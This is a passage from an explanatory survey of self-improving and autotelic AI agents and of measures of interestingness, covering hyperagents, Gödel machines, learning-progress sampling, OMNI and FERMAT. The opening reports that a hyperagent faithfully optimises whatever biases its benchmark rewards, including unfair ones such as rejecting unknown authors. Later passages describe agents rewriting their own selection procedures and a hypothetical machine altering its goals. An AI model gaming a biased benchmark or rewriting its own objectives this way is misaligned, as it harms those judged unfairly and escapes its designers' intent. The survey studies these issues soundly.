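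The agents' notes contain examples of level 1. In one run, the agent built itself a memory file without being told to. When one version's accuracy on paper review fell to 52 per cent and it was accepting 94 per cent of papers, the agent recorded that an earlier change had overcorrected. It then set its own target of 62 to 64 per cent accuracy, with 55 to 65 per cent of papers rejected. It chose this target because the fixed evaluation rewarded agreement with past conference decisions. Zhang and colleagues say that a hyperagent will faithfully optimise for whatever biases its benchmark contains. If the benchmark had rewarded rejecting papers by unknown researchers, the agent would have used the same memory and diagnosis to do that.

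A system can change how it improves itself without changing its objective. A hyperagent, for example, can change how it searches, what it remembers and how it proposes changes to itself, while its success is still measured the same way as at the start.

Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues think the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. They suggest letting tasks and evaluators evolve along with the agents. The plateau is only weak evidence that a fixed objective must end novelty, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the foundation model never changed, and nobody has run the same system with an objective that has no upper limit.

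### When agents choose their own parents

In a set of preliminary runs, the hyperagents could also edit the procedure that chooses parents. This procedure is more than a technical detail, because it determines which lines of work continue. In the main runs, each agent in the archive had a weight

w = s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) and h = 1 / (1 + n).

Here α is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents so far, and n is the number of working children the agent has produced. The program draws parents at random in proportion to their weights. Suppose one agent scores 0.1 above m and has three children. Its s is about 0.73 and its h is 1/4, so its weight is about 0.18. An agent that scores 0.1 below m but has no children has a weight of about 0.27, so the program is more likely to pick the lower-scoring agent. The formula is a meta-objective because it measures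 what is worth pursuing next rather than simply copying the benchmark score.

In the preliminary runs, the procedure for choosing parents was random at first. In each round, the newest agent in the archive chose the parents, and each parent could rewrite the procedure when it modified its own code. Within a few rounds, the agents in every run had developed some version of the upper confidence bound, a classic rule that adds a bonus to the scores of candidates with few trials. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents. In some runs, the procedure put more weight on exploration whenever the scores in the archive had become too similar.

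These runs reach level 4 to a limited extent. The agents rewrote the measure of which agents deserved more work, but the scores still came from a fixed evaluation. The agents skipped levels 2 and 3 because nobody asked them to invent tasks, so a system does not have to pass through every level in order.

The final scores, averaged over paper review and robotics, were 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable procedure and 0.532 with the researchers' formula. None of the differences was statistically significant. The runs show that agents can rewrite such a measure sensibly, but they don't show that doing so improves the agents' results.

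### A machine that demands proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after an older and more radical design by Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a *proof searcher*, which systematically looks for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function that assigns a value to what happens. According to *2006* (2007), a history and forecast of AI research, the utility function can be "arbitrary" and "user-defined".

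*The New AI* describes how the machine decides whether to rewrite itself. The machine holds a candidate program that could replace any of its current software. It installs the candidate only if it has proved that switching to it soon has higher utility than continuing to search for something better. Because the proof accounts for the alternatives, every rewrite is the best available according to the utility function. The machine may delete even its proof searcher if it can prove that this is worthwhile.

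The utility function's description is part of the code too, so the machine could in principle overwrite it. Suppose the fixed-rule melody machine worked this way, and a patron offered it a thousand extra processors on condition that it wrote awkward piano pieces for a week. It might prove that the extra processors would later yield enough new, hummable melodies to make up for the lost week. It would then install a program that followed the piano rule for seven days and then returned to the old one. The machine would have adopted the piano rule as a subgoal, which is level 1 on the ladder, although a listener who tuned in that week would think its objective had changed.

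*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) applies the Gödel machine to a more open-ended aim, a curiosity objective that rewards finding better ways to compress observations. The machine could replace all the software that makes it curious, but here too it would first have to prove that the replacement serves the curiosity objective better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses trials instead of proofs because, as Zhang and colleagues argue, it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. An agent can therefore test a change that nobody can prove useful. But a trial can't rule out that a better change exists elsewhere, so the system needs its archive to escape dead ends. In theory, the Gödel machine can rewrite far more of itself and needs no archive. In both designs, the people who build the system decide what counts as an improvement.

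### The regress

One objection is that no machine can do better, because whatever changes a goal must itself follow a rule. Let P₁ be the procedure that led the rule-changing machine to its piano rule. If P₁ never changes, the machine has a fixed rule one level up. If P₁ does change, some procedure P₂ changed it, and the same question arises about P₂. A program has finite code, so this series must end at a rule that the program never alters. If no earlier rule is fixed, the series ends at the machinery that executes the code.

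In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues face the same regress in the search for better methods. A fixed meta agent limits what the agent below it can become, and adding another agent above the meta agent only moves the limit up a level. They let the meta agent edit itself, so it needs no editor above it. The regress of standards remains, however, because the evaluator is still outside the program. They concede that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", and give as examples the hardware, the environment in which the code runs and the objective.

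*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) began to formalise Boden's theory of creativity so that people could compare creative systems in detail. In Wiggins's account, as Soros and colleagues summarise it, transformational creativity is search on a meta-level. An ordinary search looks through melodies, while a meta-level search looks through rules for making melodies. When a melody machine switches to quarter-tones, it transforms the set of melodies it can make by exploring a space of tuning systems.

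Goals can also be found by search. The rule-changing machine searches a space of scoring rules and found the piano rule there. But a search normally needs a way to rank what it finds, so this one seems to need a standard for scoring rules. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* extends Wiggins's framework to a system that is surprised by an artifact and responds by forming an intention to explore part of the design space. Transforming the space brings more surprises, which can lead to further transformations. The system's intentions could keep changing this way forever while the link from surprise to intention stayed the same.

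The regress argument shows that every program has a fixed rule somewhere, but not that every program has a fixed objective, because a rule can change goals without ranking them. For example, a third melody machine could pick a scoring rule at random each year from a list of a million. Its procedure would never change, but it wouldn't rank any scoring rule above another, so it would be odd to say that its objective had stayed the same. Similarly, the laws of physics don't change while a composer moves from opera to string quartets, but we don't conclude that the composer's taste has stayed the same.

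### Telling revision from redescription

One worry about the regress argument is that if any top-level rule can count as the system's true aim, every change of goal can be described as no change at all. One could say the rule-changing machine always aimed to follow its code, and no possible behaviour would count against this. A claim that some higher rule is the system's real and constant aim must therefore be falsifiable, and there are at least three ways to test it.

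The makers can test whether the upper rule governs the system's goals by changing the rule. If it does, the goals should change to suit the new rule, and if nothing changes, the rule only described past behaviour. Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this test when they moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents scored 0.0 at first. The researchers then froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds, after which the best of these reached a median of 0.630. The original, untrained meta agent reached 0.0 in the same number of rounds.

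They also transferred the two parts separately. The trained meta agent alone gave a gain of 0.620, and the trained task agent alone gave 0.100. What the meta agents had learned about improving agents carried over to a new standard, and they showed no lasting tendency to pursue the old one. The result fits the view that the aim came from the evaluation and that the agents had changed only their methods. The test is imperfect because the researchers picked the final agents by their scores on the new task, and so would have discarded any that still pursued the old standard.

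It also matters who can edit the upper rule. If only the makers can, the system has a fixed meta-objective, however much its goals vary beneath it. If listeners can, as in the experiment where public taste selected the tunes, the aim may drift without any decision by the software. If the system itself can, the conditions for an edit matter too. The Gödel machine can overwrite its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the current function, so being able to edit the rule does not by itself amount to revising the goal.

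The remaining test is whether the upper rule still constrains which goals the system adopts. If it does, someone who knows the rule can predict, before the system runs, some goals it will never choose. "Choose the kind of piece at which you are improving fastest" rules out pieces the machine has already mastered or cannot learn at all, whereas "Adopt whatever scoring rule your code leads you to" rules out nothing in advance. Many rules fall between these two. "Keep your listeners from switching you off", for example, would exclude some scoring rules and leave thousands open, so the constraint is a matter of degree.

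The tests can disagree, as they do for the dice machine. Its makers can swap its list of scoring rules for another, and it will pick from the new list. The machine cannot edit the list or the dice. By these two tests, its upper rule is real and fixed. But if the list has a million rules, the machine is equally likely to pick any of them, so knowing the upper rule barely helps predict what the machine will aim at next year. The Gödel machine is the reverse case, because every line of its code can change while its aim stays in force.

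Someone who believes that endless novelty requires changing goals can therefore accept the regress argument and still have a claim worth testing. The claim would be that an upper rule that excludes many goals will eventually stop yielding anything new, and that only a rule that leaves the choice of goals open can keep producing novelty.

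## Agents that invent goals under a fixed drive

Autotelic agents usually pick their goals by a fixed rule that excludes some goals and leaves many open, so they offer some evidence about whether such a rule must eventually stop producing anything new.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take the word "autotelic" from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair

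g = (z, R),

where z is a compact description of the goal, such as a set of coordinates or a sentence, and R is a function that measures progress towards it. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if its designers supplied the list of goals and the functions that score them. More advanced agents learn some of these things too.

An agent that follows instructions can have the same goals, scoring functions and skills as an autotelic agent, but someone else picks its goal each time. Letting it pick its own goals is enough to make it autotelic.

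Agents rewarded for curiosity about single actions differ more, because they don't represent goals. A robot rewarded whenever something surprises it may rattle a drawer for as long as the noise is surprising. The drawer may come open, but the robot wasn't trying to open it. Nachkov and colleagues make a similar contrast between curiosity methods, which reward individual actions, and language-model agents, which can state a whole goal in a sentence.

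Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, argue that an agent that decided everything for itself, with no regard for human needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose agents that let a teacher change how the agent represents or samples its goals. They base this proposal on guided play, in which an adult steers a child's discoveries without dictating each step. A parent might leave a drum within reach and let the child decide what to do with it. They report that education researchers consider guided play more efficient than either direct instruction or free play, and that AI research had no counterpart to it.

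An agent also has to remember what it was taught. When Nachkov and colleagues asked their agent for more novel tasks, it adjusted its choice in the next run, but it didn't save the request to its notes, so the effect soon disappeared.

### The goal exploration loop

Colas and colleagues describe a loop these agents follow, called an *intrinsically motivated goal exploration process*. Suppose a robot arm is learning to push a block around a table. Its goals are positions for the block, so z is a pair of coordinates, and the reward function gives 1 if the block stops within a centimetre of the goal and 0 otherwise. The robot looks at the table and samples a goal, say the left-hand corner. Its policy takes the scene and the goal as input and moves the arm. The block slides off course and stops in the middle of the table, and the robot stores the attempt in memory.

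The attempt earns 0 for its original goal. A robot that almost never reaches the corner would learn very little if it scored its attempts only this way. *Hindsight relabelling* lets it learn more by replacing the stored attempt's goal with one that the attempt did achieve, in this case the middle of the table. The reward function now gives 1, and the robot has a successful example of pushing the block to the middle. It trains its policy on such examples, updates its estimate of how well it can reach various positions, and samples a new goal. Some agents also revise their goal descriptions and reward function at this stage.

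### Sampling by learning progress

The loop needs a rule for choosing the next goal. Sampling uniformly wastes most of the agent's time if most goals are impossible or already easy. A common alternative is *absolute learning progress*, which is the size of the recent change in the agent's competence:

ALPₜ(g) = |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|.

Here Cₜ(g) is the agent's estimated chance of achieving goal g now, and Cₜ₋ₙ(g) is the estimate from n updates earlier. The agent samples each goal with a probability proportional to that goal's ALP. It can't measure how much it would improve with more practice, so it uses past progress as a stand-in.

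The table shows an invented example with three goals at two points in a robot's training.

| Goal | Early change in competence | Chance of selection | Later change in competence | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a jar | 0.10 to 0.12 | 9% | 0.20 to 0.50 | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 0.40 to 0.60 | 91% | 0.90 to 0.92 | 6% |
| Push a ball | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 to 0.95 | 0% |

Early on, the changes are 0.02, 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.22, so the drawer's share is 0.20/0.22, or about 91 per cent. Later, the robot has nearly mastered the drawer and has begun to make progress on the jar, perhaps because its grip has improved. It now spends most of its time on the jar, although the formula is the same.

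The rule uses the absolute change so that the agent returns to skills it is losing. If the robot's success with the ball fell from 0.95 to 0.75, the ball's ALP would be 0.20 and the robot would practise with it again. The robot can detect the decline only if it still tries the ball sometimes, so these agents usually choose some goals at random. If a fifth of the early choices were random, the shares would be about 14, 79 and 7 per cent.

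Learning progress also handles goals that depend on chance better than a rule that favours medium difficulty. Suppose one of the robot's goals is for a tossed coin to land heads. The robot succeeds half the time, so a medium-difficulty rule would keep it tossing coins forever, even though its true learning progress is zero. But if the robot measures progress by comparing its last ten tosses with the ten before, chance alone will make the two success rates differ by about 0.18 on average, almost as much as the drawer's real gain of 0.20. With a thousand tosses in each window, the average difference falls to about 0.02. Learning progress therefore works well only if the agent has plenty of data on each goal or can pool data from similar goals.

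Schmidhuber's 1991 rule rewarded improvement in prediction, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested rewarding improvement in competence instead. Physical robots that choose goals this way have since learned to use tools within a few dozen hours.

### A zoo of mostly impossible goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied the rule to a language-model agent with tens of thousands of goals. The test world, Little-Zoo, is a text game in which the agent can pick things up and grow plants and animals. Growing a lion takes a chain of steps that begins with water and a plant, so the goal is impossible in a scene without water. Of the training goals, 80 per cent were impossible, 16 per cent only required grasping something, 3.2 per cent involved growing plants, 0.7 per cent herbivores and 0.1 per cent carnivores.

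The agent was Flan-T5, a 248-million-parameter language model. It had 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, so it could try each goal only 20 times on average, too few to estimate progress on each goal separately. MAGELLAN instead trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success from the text of the goal. When the agent succeeds in growing one plant, the prediction for similar plants rises too. MAGELLAN estimates learning progress on any goal, including goals the agent has never tried, by comparing the current predictor with an older version.

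Over eight runs of each method, only MAGELLAN reached 90 per cent success in every category without the researchers grouping the goals beforehand. An agent that tracked progress on each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals left out of training, MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking.

A version with expert-defined goal groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. It had four groups of possible goals and one group for all the impossible ones. When it explored at random, it picked a group first, so only 20% of its random choices went to impossible goals, compared with about 80% of MAGELLAN's.

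This is good evidence that a fixed rule can guide an agent through 25,000 goals to the roughly 25 carnivore goals among them. The researchers supplied all the goals, so it isn't evidence that the agent can invent them. Gaven and colleagues also advise against generalising from their small model and controlled test world to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Language models left to choose

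In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave agents neither a list of goals nor a formula for choosing them. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary coding assistant, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies each spent 30 hours there. The island and the conversation reset every hour, and only the agent's own files carried over. A persona file described the agent as curious and easily bored, and the system prompt included the instruction "Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

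The agents built towers, climbed hills, set up bowling pins and ran experiments on the island's physics. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to find a shape it hadn't made yet. Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown mid-jump, which the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed.

The researchers then gave the experienced agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen agents whose memory files were empty. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the agents with empty files. The experienced agents also placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the other group. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. To check whether the written notes caused the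 differences, the researchers erased every mention of one technique, making new cubes by throwing the rock hard, from one experienced agent's files. Its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other tasks did not change.

Cloos and colleagues show that agents can learn useful things while pursuing goals that nobody assigned. They did not compare these agents with others that spent 30 hours on assigned exercises, so the experiment can't show whether the agents learned more by choosing their own goals than they would have from such exercises.

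In a more controlled test, language models often chose goals that taught them little. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, each run 50 times, with 175 people in a game with six potions. Each potion was brewed from two or four ingredients in a hidden order. In each of 144 trials, the player chose a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. The player then took a surprise test on all six potions.

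People got 40 per cent of their recipes right while learning and 64 per cent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had higher success rates than people during learning, but their rates dropped significantly on the test because they tended to find one recipe that worked and keep repeating it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a nearly perfect test score, and its mix of easy and hard potions was close to that of people.

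An agent sampling by learning progress would have switched to another goal, because a mastered recipe yields no further progress. A simple formula would have done better here than the untrained preferences of most of the models. But the models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step somewhat reduced the drop on the test, although GPT-5 still chose its goals in much the same way.

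### Where the goals run out

An agent can't choose a goal that it can't represent, so the block-pushing robot will never aim to build a tower. Many agents learn their goal space from situations they have already met, and Colas and colleagues note that these agents can sample goals only within the range of that experience. IMAGINE is an exception because it combines parts of sentences it already knows into new goals. An agent that had learned to "grow a red plant" and "lift a blue chair" could set itself the goal of lifting a red plant. It could also try to grow a chair, so it would still need a way to tell which goals are worth practising.

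Language models can describe almost any goal, but their beliefs can rule some out. One of the island agents wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing and that climbing was a dead end. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, although the other twelve all recorded a jumping technique that worked. Its false belief ruled out goals that required climbing, and it rarely had reason to test the belief again.

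The environment also has to keep supplying things to learn. If the potion game used the learning-progress rule, a player who had mastered all six recipes would make no more progress on any potion, and the rule would no longer favour any of them. Progress can also fall to zero while there is still a lot to learn. At one point in training, MAGELLAN's agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else, although it had not yet mastered the animals. When the researchers then replaced all its goals with new ones, the rule favoured none of them, and the agent had to find something learnable by chance.

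The island agents had more to do, but one that the researchers describe in detail spent its last 15 hours or so arranging the same cubes, rock and ring into a different pattern every hour. Someone watching might well have lost interest even though the patterns kept changing.

A richer environment wouldn't solve every problem, because learning progress measures only how fast competence changes, not whether the skill is worth having. Suppose an agent's goals include reciting random ten-digit numbers from memory. It can learn each number with practice, no number makes the next one easier, and the supply is practically endless, so the rule would keep the agent memorising numbers for years. An agent with limited memory might also forget old numbers as it learned new ones. Since the rule counts losses of competence as well as gains, that agent could cycle through the same short list forever.

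One variant of the rule multiplies learning progress by the agent's failure rate, to favour goals the agent still finds hard. With the early figures, the shares for the jar, the drawer and the ball would be about 18, 82 and 0 per cent. But the agent would still memorise numbers, because it starts out failing at each new one.

### Whether the goals are the agent's own

The robot chose the drawer and later the jar as goals, but it did not choose its drive for learning progress, so it's not obvious whether the goals are its own.

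One reason to think the goals are the robot's own is that the rule alone doesn't determine them. To predict whether the robot will practise with the drawer or the jar tomorrow, someone would need to know what it has tried and how well each attempt went. The thirteen island agents started with the same model, instructions and world, yet one spent most of its time drawing figures while others climbed hills and invented sports.

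People don't choose their basic drives either. Colas and colleagues point out that the human tendency to discover new skills came from evolution, which selected for reproductive success rather than for any particular skill. A child stacking blocks did not choose to enjoy stacking, but we would still say that building the tower was the child's own goal. If people had to choose every reason behind a goal for it to be their own, nobody would have goals of their own.

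An agent can also hold itself to its own standard. One of the island agents wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter criteria, although no one had asked it to juggle or was checking the results.

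Whether an agent counts as autotelic can depend on how people describe it. Colas and colleagues discuss Agent57, a program that adjusts the balance between the reward from its environment and a bonus for exploring. Its developers never described this balance as a goal. Colas and colleagues suggest treating it as one and treating the mechanism that selects it as part of the agent, which would make Agent57 autotelic without changing how it runs. If a new description is enough to make the goals the agent's own, then owning them in this sense means little.

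The robot also has no reason to stay with a goal apart from the formula. If its designers replaced learning progress with a bonus for novelty, it might immediately abandon a drawer it had only half learned to open. A child can lose interest just as quickly, but a person can also decide that a drive is misleading them and resist it, as a pianist does by practising dull scales. The robot can't do this because its formula isn't among the things it can evaluate.

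I find it most natural to say that the robot owns its choice of the drawer but not the standard behind the choice.

The standard is harder to identify with language-model agents, and experimenters sometimes supply part of it. In *TerraLingua*, the default prompt told agents that they had "no set goal" and then suggested exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference in the range of activities on the island when they removed the persona file, which might have played the same role, and shortened the system prompt for five more agents. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full persona file but did far less, and only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower.

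These are small groups, and the other models also ran in different coding assistants, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that what the agents found worth doing came mainly from the model's training and not from the request to be curious. The drive may be as fixed as a formula, since the model's weights never changed during the 30 hours. But nobody has written it down, so nobody can say in advance which goals the island agents would never choose, whereas the learning-progress rule makes that possible.

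## Interestingness and learnability as fixed measures

A robot rewarded for learning progress could spend years memorising ten-digit numbers, so researchers have also tried to measure what is worth learning, which they usually call *interestingness*. They hope to find one fixed criterion that would keep identifying worthwhile novelty however far the learner got.

A fixed criterion can select different things depending on what the learner already knows. "Practise the piece you would learn most from" picks a nursery tune for a beginner and a fugue for a concert pianist. A frozen judge is more like a set of ratings that a music critic wrote once and never revised. The ratings don't change as the pianist learns, and they may be a poor guide to music the critic could not have imagined.

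### Gains in bits

*Information gain* is the amount by which an observation changes a learner's beliefs. If the learner gives hypothesis h the probability p(h) before observation x and p(h | x) after it, the gain in bits is

Σₕ p(h | x) log₂ (p(h | x) / p(h)).

Suppose a listener thinks one of four equally likely rules produces a machine's melodies. A note that rules out two of them raises the probability of each remaining rule from 1/4 to 1/2, so the listener gains 1 bit of information about the rule. The listener gains none from television static that is equally unlikely under every rule, however surprising each burst is.

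Information gain does not exclude the ten-digit numbers, though. Each new number could have been any of ten billion, so a learner gains about 33 bits from reading it.

*Compression progress*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as a measure of interestingness, does exclude them, because it counts what the learner has to store. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes it as the fall in the total number of bits needed to describe the learner's model and, using that model, all the learner's data. Memorising a ten-digit number removes 33 bits from the description of the data but adds 33 bits to the model, so the learner makes no progress.

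Suppose instead that the learner looks at a row of 1,000 black or white pixels, which takes 1,000 bits to store as it stands. The learner notices that the second half repeats the first, and needs perhaps 20 bits to state that rule and 500 for the first half. The total falls to 520, which is 480 bits of progress. The learner then notices that the colours alternate, and replaces everything with a 40-bit description, for another 480 bits of progress. The formula has not changed, but the same row could give the learner 960 bits of progress at the start and can now give almost none.

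### Forecasting the next breakthrough

A learner finds out how much compression progress an object offers only after doing the work, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a system choosing what to study next needs a forecast. They therefore redefine interestingness as the compression progress a learner can expect if it puts in more effort. Training a second model to make this forecast is difficult because the right answer changes as the learner learns, and each training example may require a whole round of learning. They ask instead how much a learner can infer about future progress on an object from the record of its past progress.

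They join the new object and the learner's compressed record of its past into one string x, so an object can count as interesting because it helps compress things the learner already knew. Let Kʳ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. As r grows, Kʳ(x) can only stay level or fall, so its graph is a descending staircase. Each drop is a breakthrough made possible by more computation. The forecast is about whether a staircase seen only up to a certain r will drop again.

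The answer depends mainly on how long ago the last drop came. Let t be the complexity, in bits, of the models the learner has considered so far, m the complexity at which the last drop occurred, and n the length of the string. For a string drawn from either of two standard distributions, Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of another drop is about

2^(−(t − m) + O(log n)).

Expected future progress falls in the same way. Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance of a further breakthrough, apart from a correction of O(log n). But the correction can be large. For a string of a million bits, log n is about 20, so the formula may not be informative for a gap of 5 or 10 bits, only for a much longer one.

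The forecast also depends on the *prior*, the probabilities the learner assigns to strings before seeing any. Under the *length prior*, a string is as likely as if someone had typed it at random. Under the *algorithmic prior*, someone types a program at random and the string is its output, so strings with short descriptions are more common. Suppose the shortest description so far is 100 bits longer than the most complex model considered. Another drop is then about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. If a drop comes, the expected progress is about 50 bits under the algorithmic prior and 2 bits under the length prior. Multiplying these ratios gives about 2,475 times as much expected progress, which agrees with their result that the advantage grows with the square of the gap. A third prior, the *speed prior*, also penalises long-running programs. It puts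 the chance of another drop at nearly zero, because a string that needed a long computation would have been unlikely to appear.

According to this analysis, a learner should prefer whatever gave it a breakthrough most recently, and the size of the breakthrough hardly matters. MAGELLAN and similar methods favour the largest recent change instead.

These proofs measure time in an extreme way. To turn the complexity of a model into a running time, they use the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before halting. It grows faster than anything a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the prediction on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. In each, they ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000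 steps:

| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag systems | Rewrites a string of letters by fixed rules | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of 512 cells from their neighbours | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Runs programs in a language with very few instructions | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs printed the same string, comparing the fastest with the shortest showed how much extra running time could shorten the string's description. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last breakthrough grew. This average was again higher under the algorithmic prior than under the speed prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

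Three such different systems agree, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on impossible running times. But the programs were tiny, and nobody has shown that the same curve describes a neural network learning from the world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that living things and the weather are different, since each discovery about them tends to uncover new puzzles. For such objects, a long history of progress should be a better sign of further progress than one recent breakthrough, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber have not found a prior that favours such objects.

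Once every object within reach has stagnated, neither the learning-progress rule nor the forecast favours any of them, and revising the formula would not create a better object.

### A language model as judge

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a foundation model instead of a formula to judge which tasks are interesting. They argue that people can recognise an interesting task but can't define what makes it interesting, and that a foundation model can judge because its training data show what interests people.

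OMNI first weights each task using the learning-progress rule. The researchers then give a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of any task the model classifies as boring by 0.001, so a boring task would need a thousand times as much learning progress to be chosen as often as an interesting one.

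The judge's answers depend on the list of skills, so it may rate a task interesting for a beginner and dull later, but its standard for what is interesting stays fixed. Two learners with the same list would get the same answers, apart from random variation, even if one had much more to gain from a task than the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. GPT-3 judged which tasks were interesting. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least a fifth of the time. The table gives the medians of ten runs.

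| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 |

The agent with the judge also learned at least 67 of the boring tasks, which is more than the learning-progress agent learned in total. These presumably took little extra training, since an agent that can collect one piece of wood can learn to collect several. The judge did nearly as well as an ideal one that used the researchers' own classification.

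The Crafter results show that a language model can spot repetition well enough to save an agent a lot of time. The researchers decided beforehand what was boring, and in further tests they used combinations of tasks and different names for the same task. Recognising that "gather wood" repeats "collect wood" is much easier than recognising a promising direction nobody has tried. Hughes and colleagues cite OMNI for their claim that foundation models capture human notions of interestingness, but the Crafter results support that claim only for recognising repetition.

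*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also lets the model invent the tasks. The program picks a random task from an archive, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for a new, learnable task. The model then writes the task as code, including the simulated world, the reward function and a separate check for success. Next, the program has the task compared with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if the verdict is "uninteresting". Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from what an earlier robot learned on a similar task. Failed tasks also go into the archive, so that the model can avoid or simplify them.

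In one long run, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that the robot would succeed at every task. None of the three starting tasks contained moving objects, but within 200 rounds the model had proposed moving platforms, levers and deliveries. Runs with real training had to be short. In one of these, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. After a robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the model proposed a bridge with both, which a robot also learned to cross.

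Faldor and colleagues report that progress continued without stagnation for as long as they could afford to run the system. Their measure counts tasks that are learnable, that the system eventually solves, and that a foundation model considers interesting given the tasks already solved. This measure obviously favours a method that filters its tasks through a foundation model over a version without the filter. The check for success was also imperfect, agreeing with 50 human participants 72.7 per cent of the time. The long runs gave a better result. The researchers placed the tasks on a map according to their text and code, and the full system covered significantly more of the map than versions without the archive or without the request for interesting tasks. This shows that the system produced varied tasks, but not that the variety was worth having or would last.

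Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this approach works in practice but doubt that it will keep working. A person and a machine have different knowledge and learn differently, so the things a person would find worth learning next may not help the machine improve. A chess student might gain a lot from a hundred simple endgames that would teach a chess program nothing. They add that a language model cannot examine its own workings to detect where it is about to improve, and that nobody knows how well it can distinguish promising directions from unproductive ones in areas people have never explored.

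The objection is weaker against OMNI than against a judge used alone, because OMNI's learning-progress rule already measures what the machine can learn. The objection also assumes that the goal is to advance the machine. If the goal is to produce things people value, a judge with human taste is appropriate, and the only worry is that its taste is out of date. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a growing archive could help the judge make sensible choices well beyond its training data, but they have not tested this.

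### Measures learned from mathematicians

A system can also learn its measure of interestingness. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment where a program starts with a few concepts and applies rules to make more. One rule turns "x times z equals y" into "there is some z such that x times z equals y", which is the concept of divisibility. Other rules propose conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. Most of what the rules can produce is worthless, so the program needs a function that scores each concept given the theory so far.

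The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write such functions and then vary the best ones over 64 rounds. In one version, EvoAbstract, a model also extracted useful pieces of code from successful functions for later ones to reuse. To test a function, the researchers let it guide exploration for 60 seconds at a time and counted how many known concepts and statements the program recovered. They used one list of 180 number theory entries from an introductory textbook and another of 67 entries for a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements.

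Starting from basic arithmetic, a program that chose at random recovered about 4.4 entries on average. The best handwritten function, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, recovered 8.6. Plain evolution reached 22.4, and EvoAbstract reached 24.0. The difference between the last two means little because EvoAbstract's results varied widely and plain evolution did better from both other starting points. The evolved functions led the program to powers and prime numbers.

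In this experiment the measure of interestingness changes while the outer test stays fixed, as at level 4 on the ladder of goal changes. The outer test is a list of things people already know, so the score can never exceed 180, and a measure that led to a valuable new branch of mathematics would get no points for that. Tsoukalas and colleagues show that a search can find a measure that is much better than the hand-written ones at leading to familiar concepts. They did not test whether the same measure would help find unfamiliar ones.

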